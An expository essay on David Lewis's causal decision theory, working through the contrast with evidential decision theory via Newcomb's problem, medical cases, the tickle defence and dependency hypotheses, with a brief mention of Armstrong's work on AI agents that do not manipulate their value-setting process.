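# Lewis's causal decision theory and agents that are indifferent to changes in their values

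## Belief, value and options: what the rival theories share

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent should rank its available acts by what they would bring about. The philosopher David Lewis gave one of the theory's standard formulations in *Causal decision theory* (1981). On its main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent ranks acts by how good a sign each one is, so the best act is the one it would most like to learn it will perform. The two rankings usually agree, because an act that produces good results is normally also evidence of them. They differ when an act indicates something that it does nothing to produce.

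The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the theory to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. In this problem, two accepted principles of decision theory give opposite answers. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed solving it by weighting each outcome of an act by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen", instead of the usual probability of the outcome given the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published the idea in 1978, and distinguished causal from evidential decision theory. Howard Sobel (1978) and Brian Skyrms (1980) built further versions, and Skyrms's did not use conditionals of this kind. Lewis added his own formula to these theories and argued that causal decision theorists share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis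 and formulation. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009) recalls that as a young adherent of the theory he found this view too ecumenical.

The same question arose much later in research on artificial agents. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies agents that learn what to value while they act, and asks how to design one that will not manipulate the process that sets its values. Such an agent chooses by an expected-utility sum over possible worlds, weighting each world by its probability given that the agent "would" choose the act. This can mean either the probability of the world on learning that the agent has chosen the act, or the probability that the world would come about if the agent did choose it. Armstrong cites Lewis at this point, and agents built on the two readings may choose differently.

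### Credence

A possible world is a complete way things might be, settled down to the last detail. A proposition is a set of worlds, namely those in which it is true. The agent does not know which world is the actual one, so it spreads its belief over many of them. Its credence function C gives every world a number between 0 and 1, the numbers add up to 1, and the agent's credence in a proposition is the total for the worlds in it:

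C(X) = the sum of C(w) over all worlds w in X

Lewis pretends that there are only finitely many worlds. He knew how to do without this simplification, but thought the extra mathematics would distract readers more than the simplification would mislead them.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a convenient example. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she does not. Suppose also that she is undecided, with credence 0.5 that she will study. Lumping together all worlds that are alike in the respects she cares about leaves four:

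| World | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| She studies and passes | 0.45 | 1 |
| She studies and fails | 0.05 | −8 |
| She does not study and passes | 0.10 | 5 |
| She does not study and fails | 0.40 | −2 |

Her credence that she will pass is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. Her conditional credence, C(X|A), is her credence in X on the supposition of learning A. It equals C(XA) / C(A), where XA means that X and A are both true. Her conditional credence in passing given studying is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

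The ratio is undefined when C(A) is zero, so an agent that is certain it will not perform an act has no conditional credences on that act and cannot use them to work out how good the act would be. Lewis avoided this difficulty by assuming that agents never have such certainty. Rabinowicz reports that Lewis objected to absolute certainty because he took it to be a resolution never to change one's mind, whatever happens. The assumption is easier to grant for people, who can rarely predict themselves with certainty, than for a program that can inspect its own code. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with artificial agents that have to reason about themselves, gives the example of an agent choosing between a $5 and a $10 bill. If the agent knows it will take the ten, it gets a division by zero when it tries to calculate the expected utility of taking the five.

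### Value and the averaging rule

The last column of the table gives the student's value function, V. For a single world w, V(w) measures how satisfactory the agent would find it if w were actual. It covers whatever the agent cares about, selfish or not. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. If the student multiplied all four values by 10 and added 3, she would rank everything as before.

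For a proposition, value is an expectation. Michael Titelbaum explains the idea for beginners: multiply each value that a quantity might take by your credence that it will take that value, then add up the results. Here the quantity is the value of the actual world, and the credences are conditional on the proposition:

V(X) = the sum of C(w|X) × V(w) over all worlds w

For studying this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and for not studying 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. The formula also applies to propositions that are not acts, such as passing. Before she learns anything, the student estimates the world's value at −0.25. Learning that she has passed would raise that estimate to about 1.73, which is the value of passing. V measures only this effect of news on her estimate. Her opinion about whether she will study has no effect on V(study). If her confidence that she will study rose from 0.5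 to 0.9 and her conditional credences stayed the same, V(study) would still be 0.1.

It is seldom practical to sum over single worlds. A partition is a set of propositions, or cells, of which exactly one is true in every world; "pass" and "fail" form one. The averaging rule allows the agent to calculate with cells instead:

V(A) = the sum of C(Z|A) × V(AZ) over all cells Z of a partition

The rule follows from the definition of V. For any world w in which A and Z are both true, C(w|A) equals C(Z|A) × C(w|AZ). If we substitute this into the definition and group the worlds by cell, each cell Z contributes C(Z|A) times the sum that defines V(AZ).

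The rule works with any partition. Suppose the exam may be easy or hard, and the student gives each equal credence whether or not she studies. If she studies, she is sure to pass an easy exam and 80% confident of passing a hard one. Then studying with an easy exam has value 1, and studying with a hard one has value 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−8) = −0.8. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.1, the same as before. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that one could contest the rule, but even causal decision theorists tend to accept it.

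The weights in the rule are conditional on the act. The student might reason that she should not study, because she does better not to study whether she is going to pass (5 against 1) or fail (−2 against −8). In effect she gives passing the same weight whatever she does. If that weight is her overall credence of 0.55 that she will pass, studying has an expected value of −3.05 and not studying has one of 1.85. This reasoning ignores that studying makes a pass more likely, which the conditional weights take into account.

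The student could also correct the mistake by redrawing the table with states that do not depend on what she does, then using her unconditional credences in those states as weights. According to the textbook chapter, the two theories differ over what "depend" means here. Requiring the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts gives evidential decision theory, while requiring causal independence gives causal decision theory. States are probabilistically independent of the acts if learning of an act leaves the agent's credences in those states unchanged.

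### Options

An agent's options are also propositions, and they form a partition, so the agent will make exactly one of them true. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis defines them as the most specific propositions about the agent's present action that the agent can make true at will.

Both halves of the definition are necessary. If options could be more specific than the agent can control, "Do not study, and pass" could count as one. The student should then choose it, because it has the highest value in her table, 5. But although she can decide not to study, she cannot make herself pass by deciding to.

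Options that are too broad cause a less obvious error. Suppose another student with the same values can study either in the library, where she would be 95% confident of passing, or in front of the television, where she would be 50% confident. The first option has value 0.55 and the second −3.5. Knowing her habits, she thinks that if she studies at all, there is a 20% chance she will do it in the library. By the averaging rule, the broad proposition "study" then has value 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × (−3.5) = −2.69. If not studying is worth −0.6 to her, as it was to the first student, it looks better than studying, even though her best option is to study in the library. The error arises because the broad option treats where she studies, which she controls, as an uncertainty about the world. With the narrowest options, her forecast of her own laziness doesn't affect the comparison.

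The definition has a gap, though. Suppose that an agent can raise its hand at will, and that Caesar did cross the Rubicon. By raising its hand, the agent makes it true that its hand is up and Caesar crossed the Rubicon, which is more specific than that its hand is up. Read literally, the definition would include every settled fact in the agent's options, even facts the agent has never heard of. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says the definition goes wrong because it ignores what the agent knows. He points out that an agent's options can all entail that Caesar crossed the Rubicon without causing trouble, provided the agent is certain that he did, but facts the agent is unsure of do cause trouble. If the examiner has already set a hard paper, the first student's option would be "study, and the paper is hard", with value −0.8, although she has no idea which paper she will face. Any repair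 has to tie options to the agent's beliefs, and both theories need such a repair because they start from the same options. Lewis called credence, value and options "neutral ground" between the two.

### Choosing by good news

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis took to be the best-known form of decision theory, needs nothing more. On this theory, a rational agent realises an option with the highest value. Lewis called this rule, which is the rule of evidential decision theory, V-maximising. For the first student, studying has value 0.1 and her other option has value −0.6, so by this rule she should study.

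Lewis explained the rule's motive sympathetically, although he was about to reject the rule. If the agent learned that some option A holds, it would move to its credences conditional on A, and its estimate of the value of the actual world would become V(A). The best news it could get about its own act is therefore that it is realising the option with the highest value. Lewis put the advice as "You make the news, so make the news you like best", since people usually can't choose what news they receive, but the agent can choose this news because it is about what the agent does.

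V-maximising has other advantages. It makes no use of the concept of causation, which many philosophers have found obscure and which Bertrand Russell wanted removed from philosophy. The agent's credences alone settle whether one proposition is evidence for another. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds that the rule makes calculation easier, since the agent can work directly with the outcomes of an act and needs no special set of states. The chapter also notes that opponents of the rule must accept that a rational agent will sometimes choose an act it finds less desirable than another it could have chosen, which is on the face of it a strange claim about rationality.

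Lewis granted much of this. He called the theory simple, elegant, powerful and conceptually economical, and he accepted that it works well enough when the causal relations are right for it, as he thought they very often are. They are right in the student's case, where studying is good news about the exam because it helps her to pass. By choosing the best news, she also chooses the act with the best results.

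## Lewis's argument against choosing by good news

Lewis argued against V-maximising with a case in which an act indicates an outcome without helping to cause it. An agent can take or leave a small good. It may also suffer a great evil, but it is convinced that nothing it does now will affect whether that happens. It also thinks that some earlier state, equally outside its control, would both incline it to take the good and make the evil more likely. Taking the good is therefore a sign that the earlier state obtains and the evil is more likely.

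Lewis thought the agent should obviously take the good. If the earlier state already exists, the agent cannot remove it by acting in a way that its absence would have made more likely. He stipulated that neither dismay at the bad news nor the thrill or merit of boldly facing the worst significantly changes the value of taking the good. Without this stipulation, someone who would spend years in dread could have a good reason to avoid the news.

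### The threshold for declining

Let G be the proposition that the agent takes the good, and E the proposition that it suffers the evil. The good adds g to the value of a world, the evil subtracts e, and a world with neither has value 0.

| | Evil (E) | No evil (not-E) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the good (G) | g − e | g |
| Decline it (not-G) | −e | 0 |

The averaging rule, applied to the partition of E and not-E, gives:

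V(G) = C(E|G) × (g − e) + C(not-E|G) × g = g − e × C(E|G)

V(not-G) = −e × C(E|not-G)

Declining has the higher value when −e × C(E|not-G) is greater than g − e × C(E|G). Rearranging and dividing by e gives Lewis's condition:

C(E|G) − C(E|not-G) > g/e

The left side measures how much bad news the agent gets by taking the good, and the right side is the size of the good relative to the evil.

Suppose that g = 1 and e = 100, and that the agent's credence in the evil is 0.6 if it takes the good and 0.4 if it declines. Then V(G) = 1 − 60 = −59 and V(not-G) = −40, so a V-maximiser declines. The difference between the two credences is 0.2, twenty times the threshold of 0.01. A V-maximiser would still decline if the correlation were much weaker. With credences of 0.51 and 0.49, V(G) = −50 and V(not-G) = −49.

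Yet taking the good is better by 1 in both columns of the table. The student's similar argument against studying failed because passing depended on whether she studied, whereas here the evil does not depend on the act. If the agent gives the evil a weight of 0.5 whichever act it is considering, taking the good comes to −49 and declining to −50. Taking the good is also better by 1 at any other fixed weight, and Lewis's own rule, U-maximising, gives this result.

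Lewis wrote that to decline is to "play the ostrich". The agent avoids bad news by giving up something it wanted, but this does nothing about the evil. He concluded that a theory that recommends declining "stands refuted".

The refutation also requires a premise about rationality: if the agent cannot influence the evil, then what its act indicates about the evil is no reason for or against the act. An evidential theorist can accept the algebra and reject this premise. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, ultimately side with Lewis but explain the intuition behind the evidential view. An agent that wants to know how well off it would be if it performed an act has reason to consider only the worlds where it performs that act, and its credence in the evil within those worlds is its credence conditional on the act. On this view, the evidential agent has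 not overlooked any causal fact. It knows that declining does not prevent the evil, but it still expects a better outcome if it declines.

### Newcomb's boxes

Newcomb's problem has the same structure with more extreme numbers. The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

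| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The $1,000 is the small good, and going without the million is the great evil. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, but taking one is much better news. Suppose that the agent values money in proportion to its amount, and that whichever choice it makes, it has credence p that the predictor foresaw it. Then:

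V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The first is greater when 2p exceeds 1.001, so a V-maximiser takes one box if it thinks the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 51%, taking one box is worth $510,000 and taking both is worth $491,000. At 99%, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000.

The predictor need not be equally good at foreseeing both choices. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) averaged the agent's credence that the predictor is right given that the agent takes both boxes and the credence that it is right given that the agent takes one. A V-maximiser takes one box if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This is the g/e condition in another form. Suppose the predictor never fills the opaque box for people who take both, and fills it for only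 two in every thousand people who take one. The average is 0.501, just over the threshold. Taking one box is then worth $2,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so a V-maximiser still takes one.

In the original story the predictor is almost infallible. As Lewis remarked, this means imagining someone with the "mind-boggling" power to detect the whole combination of earlier causes that would lead the agent to choose one way or the other, and some philosophers refused to draw any lesson from such a far-fetched case. But a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss produces the same conflict, which makes that refusal harder to defend. Other philosophers have made an exception for a completely reliable predictor, arguing that the choice is then simply between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Howard Sobel with the causal theorist's answer, which is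 that an agent that takes one box is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both.

### Medical cases and the Prisoners' Dilemma

In a medical Newcomb problem, a common cause takes the predictor's place. Lewis's examples are eating eggs, smoking and loafing. The agent enjoys one of these and believes it does no harm, but also believes that a hidden medical condition inclines people to indulge in it and later makes them ill. Indulging is then a symptom of the condition. Suppose the pleasure is worth 1 and the illness −1,000, and the agent's credence in falling ill is 0.10 if it indulges and 0.09 if it abstains. Indulging then has a value of −99 and abstaining −90, so a V-maximiser abstains from a pleasure it believes is harmless.

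In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a standard example in game theory, two people who cannot communicate each do better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. Lewis argued that it consists of two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000 or decline it, and declining causes the other to receive $1,000,000. Each gets $1,000,000 if both decline and $1,000 if both take the money. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

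Each prisoner is offered a thousand and may also receive a million, but can do nothing to bring the million about. A prisoner gets the million if and only if the other declines the thousand, whereas in Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction. Lewis argued that this difference is superficial. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it, and nobody has to actually make a prediction. The million only has to depend on some process whose result could support one. The best process of that kind is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in the same situation and seeing what it does. Another person in the same situation is a rough replica, and since the threshold is only 0.5005, the replica can be very rough.

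Lewis considered Prisoners' Dilemmas "deplorably common in real life" and offered them to readers who distrusted fanciful examples. They may well be common, but the two theories conflict in only some of them. Lewis acknowledged in a footnote that the conflict disappears if the prisoners are too unlike each other, if they tend to choose at random, or if r is too high. His payoffs make r tiny. If declining cost a prisoner $1,000 and the other's declining were worth only $2,000, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and a V-maximiser would decline only if it thought the other prisoner quite likely to choose as it did.

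### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists agree that the smoker should smoke, but argue that V-maximising leads to the same choice. Suppose the hidden condition leads to smoking only by making people want to smoke. Someone who notices this desire (the "tickle") before choosing already has the bad news, and learns nothing more about the condition from their choice.

Suppose noticing the desire raises the agent's credence in the evil to 0.6. If the desire is the only link between the condition and the act, that credence stays at 0.6 whether the agent takes the good or declines it. With the earlier figures, g = 1 and e = 100, taking the good now has value −59 and declining it has value −60, so a V-maximiser takes it. Taking the good is still correlated with the evil across the population, but an agent that knows its own desires no longer treats its choice as evidence of the evil.

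Ellery Eells developed this defence and extended it to Newcomb's boxes. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe his argument, the prediction and the choice both stem from the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent can feel their influence before it acts. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes a version in which a fully rational agent first calculates the values of its options and tentatively favours one. The agent can then use this inclination as evidence about itself before it acts.

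Lewis conceded that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to agents who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may not know how strong those beliefs and desires are until they act. He quoted E. M. Forster: "How can I tell what I think till I see what I say?" For such agents the act can still be news, and V-maximising can still lead them to decline the small good.

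The reply is enough for Lewis's purpose, since he wanted to show that V-maximising fails as a general rule. But it makes the counterexamples depend on a particular gap in self-knowledge. A deliberating agent is always unsure about something, if only about what it will do. The conflict arises only when what it does not know about itself is also correlated with the evil. Lewis's argument does not settle how often that happens, which depends on the agent's psychology or design.

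Later work has asked whether deliberation can supply the missing self-knowledge. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies dynamical models, which represent deliberation as a process over time. Critics had used such models against the tickle defence. Huttegger argues that, on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, the defence works for some deliberative processes, though he calls his proposal modest.

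### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Other evidential theorists accept that the two rules conflict and defend taking one box. People who take one box usually leave with a million, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. These theorists argue that if taking both boxes were the rational choice, the people who do it would not usually end up poorer.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. When they chose, the opaque box was already empty, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He called such riches a "pre-reward" to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes them. Isaacs and Levinstein explain the reply by comparing people whose opaque boxes have the same contents. Whether the box is full or empty, those who take both boxes do better than those who take one. One-boxers are richer on average because more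 of them find a full box.

Lewis did not think this answer should persuade a one-boxer. It relies on the principle that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational choices to be richly rewarded in advance. He asked whether both sides had to accept that principle, whichever account of rationality is correct, and concluded that one-boxers could consistently reject it.

To prove this, he imagined a predictor who announces a million for whichever choice is irrational by the standard of V-maximising. If that choice is to take one box, then taking one box is nearly conclusive evidence of a million. This gives it the higher value, so it is not irrational after all. The same reasoning applies if the irrational choice is to take both. If the two choices were tied, neither would be irrational, so the predictor would never leave a million. But then taking both would be better by $1,000, and the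 choices would not be tied. The predictor's offer is therefore impossible. Choices that are irrational by the one-boxer's standard can be richly pre-rewarded only by surprise, and the two-boxers in Newcomb's problem knew what to expect. Lewis called the result a "standoff".

The standoff persists because one-boxers compare everyone who takes one box with everyone who takes both, while two-boxers compare what a single agent could get from each choice, given what is already in the boxes. *Newcomb University* gives the two-boxer's reply for an agent who follows the causal theory and keeps receiving electric shocks. All the outcomes typically available to this agent involve a shock, so choosing an ordinary shock over a worse one does not count against the theory. Opponents can answer with a different notion of an available outcome, such as Arif Ahmed's, and the two sides then disagree about which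 notion matters.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal theorists can say that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will prompt a favourable prediction. They can still hold that taking one box is irrational once the prediction has been made. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, tries to reconnect rational choice with money. In a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer comes to adopt a new causal theory on which the long-run symptom of rationality is creating wealth rather than having it. The two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever is already there. A one-boxer could reply that this measure builds in the causal standard.

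Critics of evidential theory have also looked for cases in which its followers end up poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss two. In Frank Arntzenius's case (2008), a predictor foresees whether the agent will win or lose its bets, and an evidential agent tends to lose money in the long run. Ahmed and Huw Price objected that it is odd to predict winning and losing, and odd for an argument to apply only to the long run. In Ian Wells's case (2019), the evidential agent is certain to end up poorer than the causal one. But the two agents have different credences about what they will do, so they do not face the same decision.

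### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein think that evidential theorists do manage the news, but that Newcomb's problem is a poor way to show it. Functional decision theory and cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box, but not because it is good news. In functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as determining what its decision procedure outputs wherever that procedure runs, including in the predictor's simulation. In cohesive decision theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the start of its life.

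In a closer case, the agent can pay $1 to avoid learning what is in the opaque box before it chooses. If it learns, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. An evidential agent therefore pays. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this awkward for evidential theory but not decisive, because the agent is paying to prevent a later choice that it already regards as bad.

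In the example they prefer, no later choice is at stake. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, and it is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light in any later round is red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees red.

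If he does not pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he does pay, this may be the second round, and his own earlier payment may have produced the red light, which would make the light worthless as evidence. His credence in torture is therefore lower. If he cares enough about avoiding torture compared with keeping a dollar or two, he maximises V by paying, although paying does not affect the coin. Both causal and functional decision theory recommend keeping the money.

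The calculation depends on how John should reason when he does not know which round he is in, which philosophers dispute. On one minority view, seeing red tells him only that he sees red at least once, so paying makes no difference to his credence in torture. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the reverse, so that no two flashes look the same to John. In this version, they calculate that his credence in torture is about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he does not. They also offer a version with twins who are sure to choose alike, for readers who regard memory loss as a failure of rationality.

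The tickle defence does not help here, because the correlation is with what John chooses, not with any desire he could notice beforehand. Ahmed, whom Isaacs and Levinstein cite, would reserve the word "ostrich" for an agent that manipulates its beliefs directly, say by taking a pill that makes it think everything is fine. Evidential theory does not recommend that, but its recommendation to John is still hard to defend by the one-boxer's own test, because those who pay are tortured exactly as often as those who refuse and end up a dollar or two poorer.

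## Dependency hypotheses and Lewis's rule

In each of these cases the agent knows that its act has no effect on the thing it dreads. V-maximising does not use this knowledge, because C(X|A) can be the same whether A causes X or is only a sign of it. Lewis kept credence, value and options as they were and added propositions about what depends on what, which he called dependency hypotheses.

A dependency hypothesis, K, is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present act. If something will happen whatever the agent does, K includes that fact. If the agent can affect something, K includes how much the agent can affect it and which act would have which effect.

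### Bruce the cat

Lewis illustrated the idea with his cat, Bruce. Lewis can brush Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr at all. A hypothesis pairs each act with the purring that would follow it. With three possibilities for each of three acts, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses, though some of them deserve very little credence. Here are three of them:

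| Act | Full control | Partial control | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush Bruce | Loud purring | Soft purring | No purring |
| Stroke Bruce | Soft purring | Soft purring | No purring |
| Leave Bruce alone | No purring | No purring | No purring |

Under six of the 27 hypotheses, Lewis has full control and can get any of the three results by choosing the right act. Under 18, he can get only two of them. Under the other three, Bruce does the same thing whatever Lewis does.

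Each cell of the table is a counterfactual, a conditional of the form "if A were done, S would happen". The last row of all three columns is the counterfactual "if Lewis left Bruce alone, Bruce would not purr". Lewis could not tell from this alone whether the purring depends on him. In the first two columns Bruce would be silent because nobody was touching him, and in the third he would be silent whatever Lewis did. Only a whole column, with one counterfactual for each act, expresses dependence or independence.

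Gibbard and Harper's test for causal independence also needs more than one counterfactual. Dorst reports in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that, under this test, a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold after one act exactly when it would hold after the other.

Lewis allowed only counterfactuals whose two halves describe entirely distinct occurrences that can cause or be caused. "If I stroked Bruce, my hand would move" does not qualify, because moving the hand is part of stroking him. Lewis also excluded back-tracking counterfactuals, which reason from an act back to its likely cause and then forward to something else this cause would produce.

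Lewis's example is a man who is convinced that stroking has no influence on purring, but who also believes that he wouldn't stroke Bruce unless he were in a certain mood, and that this mood makes Bruce purr softly by "emotional telepathy". In one sense, the man can agree that Bruce would purr softly if stroked, because the man would then have to be in the mood. But in this sense the conditional doesn't describe an effect of stroking, so it cannot be part of a pattern of causal dependence.

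This exclusion affects what the theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. Someone facing the boxes may reason that if they took only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and so the million would be there. This reasoning also back-tracks, from the choice to the character that led to it, and then goes forward to the prediction. If dependency hypotheses could include such conditionals, the contents of the box would count as depending on the choice, and a rule based on these hypotheses would recommend taking one box. Lewis's decision theory only requires that causal counterfactuals differ from back-tracking ones. He believed that the causal ones could be identified without using the concept of causation, but he left that to his other papers.

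### Why exactly one hypothesis is true, and why the agent cannot choose which

Dependency hypotheses form a partition, meaning that exactly one is true in each world. Two different hypotheses cannot both be true, because they must differ on what would happen if the agent performed at least one of the available acts. For example, it cannot be true both that Bruce would purr loudly if Lewis brushed him and that he would not purr if Lewis brushed him.

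At least one dependency hypothesis must be true because the things the agent cares about always depend on its act in some way, counting complete independence as one of the ways. The hypothesis that is true in a world fully describes how they depend on the act there. It is less clear that a list of plain counterfactuals can always supply this description. If Bruce is so capricious that there is no fact about what he would do if Lewis stroked him, none of the 27 patterns is true. Lewis first assumed that each world has some pattern that holds in it, and returned to the difficulty later in his paper.

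The agent may control whether Bruce purrs, but it has no control over whether it has that ability. Suppose Lewis could make Bruce more responsive by feeding him first. Feeding is then another of Lewis's options, and the true dependency hypothesis already includes what would happen if he took it. Any difference a present act can make is a difference between rows of the same column, so no act can move the agent to another column. Lewis wrote that an agent may wonder which particular things it can influence, but cannot rationally doubt that the dependency hypotheses are entirely outside its influence.

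This holds only for present acts. If Lewis had trained Bruce last year, a different hypothesis might be true today. What Lewis does today may also affect how Bruce will respond tomorrow, but tomorrow's choice will have its own dependency hypotheses.

The student who wonders whether to study gives a more practical example. Passing is not a dependency hypothesis, because it may depend on what she does. "She will pass if and only if she studies" is one. There are four hypotheses about how passing depends on studying, and these credences fit her earlier figures of 0.9 for passing if she studies and 0.2 for passing if she does not:

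| Hypothesis | Credence | Value if she studies | Value if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| She passes either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| She passes only if she studies | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| She fails either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |
| She passes only if she does not study | 0 | −8 | 5 |

She argued mistakenly that she would do better not to study, whether she was going to pass or fail. That argument does not work with this table, because not studying is better on the first and third hypotheses but worse on the second, which has most of her credence.

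### The formula

For each hypothesis, the agent asks how good the world would be if it did A and that hypothesis were true. It weights the answer by its present credence in the hypothesis, and then adds up the results:

U(A) = the sum of C(K) × V(AK) over all dependency hypotheses K

Lewis's rule, U-maximising, is to choose an option with the highest U. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the same formula, along with the averaging rule for V, which works with any partition and so works with this one:

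V(A) = the sum of C(K|A) × V(AK) over all dependency hypotheses K

The two sums use the same values V(AK) and differ only in their weights. The weights in V(A) are the agent's credences in the hypotheses on the supposition that it learns A, while those in U(A) are its current credences.

It follows that the two agree whenever C(K|A) = C(K) for every K, since the sums are then identical term by term. This is the case when the act is no evidence about what depends on what. The student's decision to study, for instance, may tell her nothing about whether she is someone who needs to study. If so, then for studying

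U(study) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

and for not studying

U(not study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6

These are the values that V gave. Studying is still very good news about passing, but that is because it helps, and U includes that effect too.

The two formulas also agree for an agent that is certain which hypothesis is true, because its credence in that hypothesis stays at 1 whatever it learns about its act. So they can give different values only if the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true and its act is evidence about it. Even then, the two rules often recommend the same option, because the shift in the weights may be too small to change the ranking.

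Rabinowicz explains why an act's merely evidential value does not affect U. If an act is good news but doesn't help bring anything about, it is good news because it is evidence for some hypotheses over others. In U, the weights of the hypotheses don't depend on the act, and each term is calculated on the assumption that its hypothesis is true, so the act can't provide any further evidence about it.

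This works only if the cells of the partition are dependency hypotheses. V(A) is the same whichever partition the agent uses, but a sum with unconditional weights depends on the partition. If the student uses "pass" and "fail" instead of dependency hypotheses, she repeats her original mistake. If an agent uses the trivial partition, which has one cell containing every world, that cell has credence 1 and the sum reduces to V(A). An agent with too coarse a partition would therefore maximise V while thinking that it followed Lewis.

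Extra causal detail does no such harm. In a 1982 paper, Rabinowicz criticised Lewis for treating his dependency hypotheses as equivalent to a construction of Sobel's that covered more. Lewis admitted the mistake and distinguished practical dependency hypotheses, which cover only the things the agent cares about, from full ones, which cover everything. He had defined the practical kind, but said that using full hypotheses throughout would have made no difference.

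For example, suppose a practical hypothesis K splits into two full ones, K′ and K″, which differ only over whether stroking Bruce disturbs some dust that nobody cares about. Then V(AK′) and V(AK″) both equal V(AK). The two new terms add up to C(K′) × V(AK) + C(K″) × V(AK), which equals C(K) × V(AK), the term they replaced.

The credences in the formula reflect the agent's own opinions about causes, and Lewis's rule doesn't test whether those opinions are correct. If the agent wrongly believes that eating eggs will make it ill, it gives high credence to a hypothesis on which eggs do so, and it maximises U by not eating them.

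### The small good and the great evil

In the case that Lewis used against V-maximising, the agent is convinced that nothing it does will affect the evil. That leaves two hypotheses: K1, on which the evil comes whatever the agent does, and K0, on which it does not come whatever the agent does. With g = 1 and e = 100, the values are:

| | K1 | K0 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the good (G) | −99 | 1 |
| Decline it (not-G) | −100 | 0 |

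If the agent has credence 0.5 in each hypothesis, then

U(G) = 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × 1 = −49

U(not-G) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

so it takes the good. V-maximising uses the same four values, but it weights K1 by 0.6 for taking the good and by 0.4 for declining, which gives the earlier results of −59 and −40.

U(G) exceeds U(not-G) by 1 whatever the agent's credence in K1, but both values change with the agent's forecast of its own choice. Suppose the agent becomes 90% confident that it will take the good. Its credence in K1 is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and U(G) and U(not-G) drop to −57 and −58. V(G) and V(not-G) stay at −59 and −40, since they depend only on the conditional credences. In this example the forecast lowers both utilities equally and doesn't change their ranking, but the formula doesn't guarantee this for every decision.

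What if the agent is not quite convinced that the evil is outside its control? Let it give credence q to a third hypothesis, on which the evil comes if it takes the good and otherwise does not. On this hypothesis taking the good is worse by 99, and on the others it is better by 1. Then:

U(G) − U(not-G) = (1 − q) × 1 − q × 99 = 1 − 100q

The agent should decline if q is greater than 0.01, or in general if q is greater than g/e. Lewis's condition for a V-maximiser uses the same fraction, but a V-maximiser compares it with the difference between two conditional credences, C(E|G) − C(E|not-G), while this agent compares it with q, its credence that taking the good would bring about the evil. A causal decision theorist who enjoys smoking, and is 2% confident that it causes a disease a hundred times as bad as the pleasure is good, should therefore abstain.

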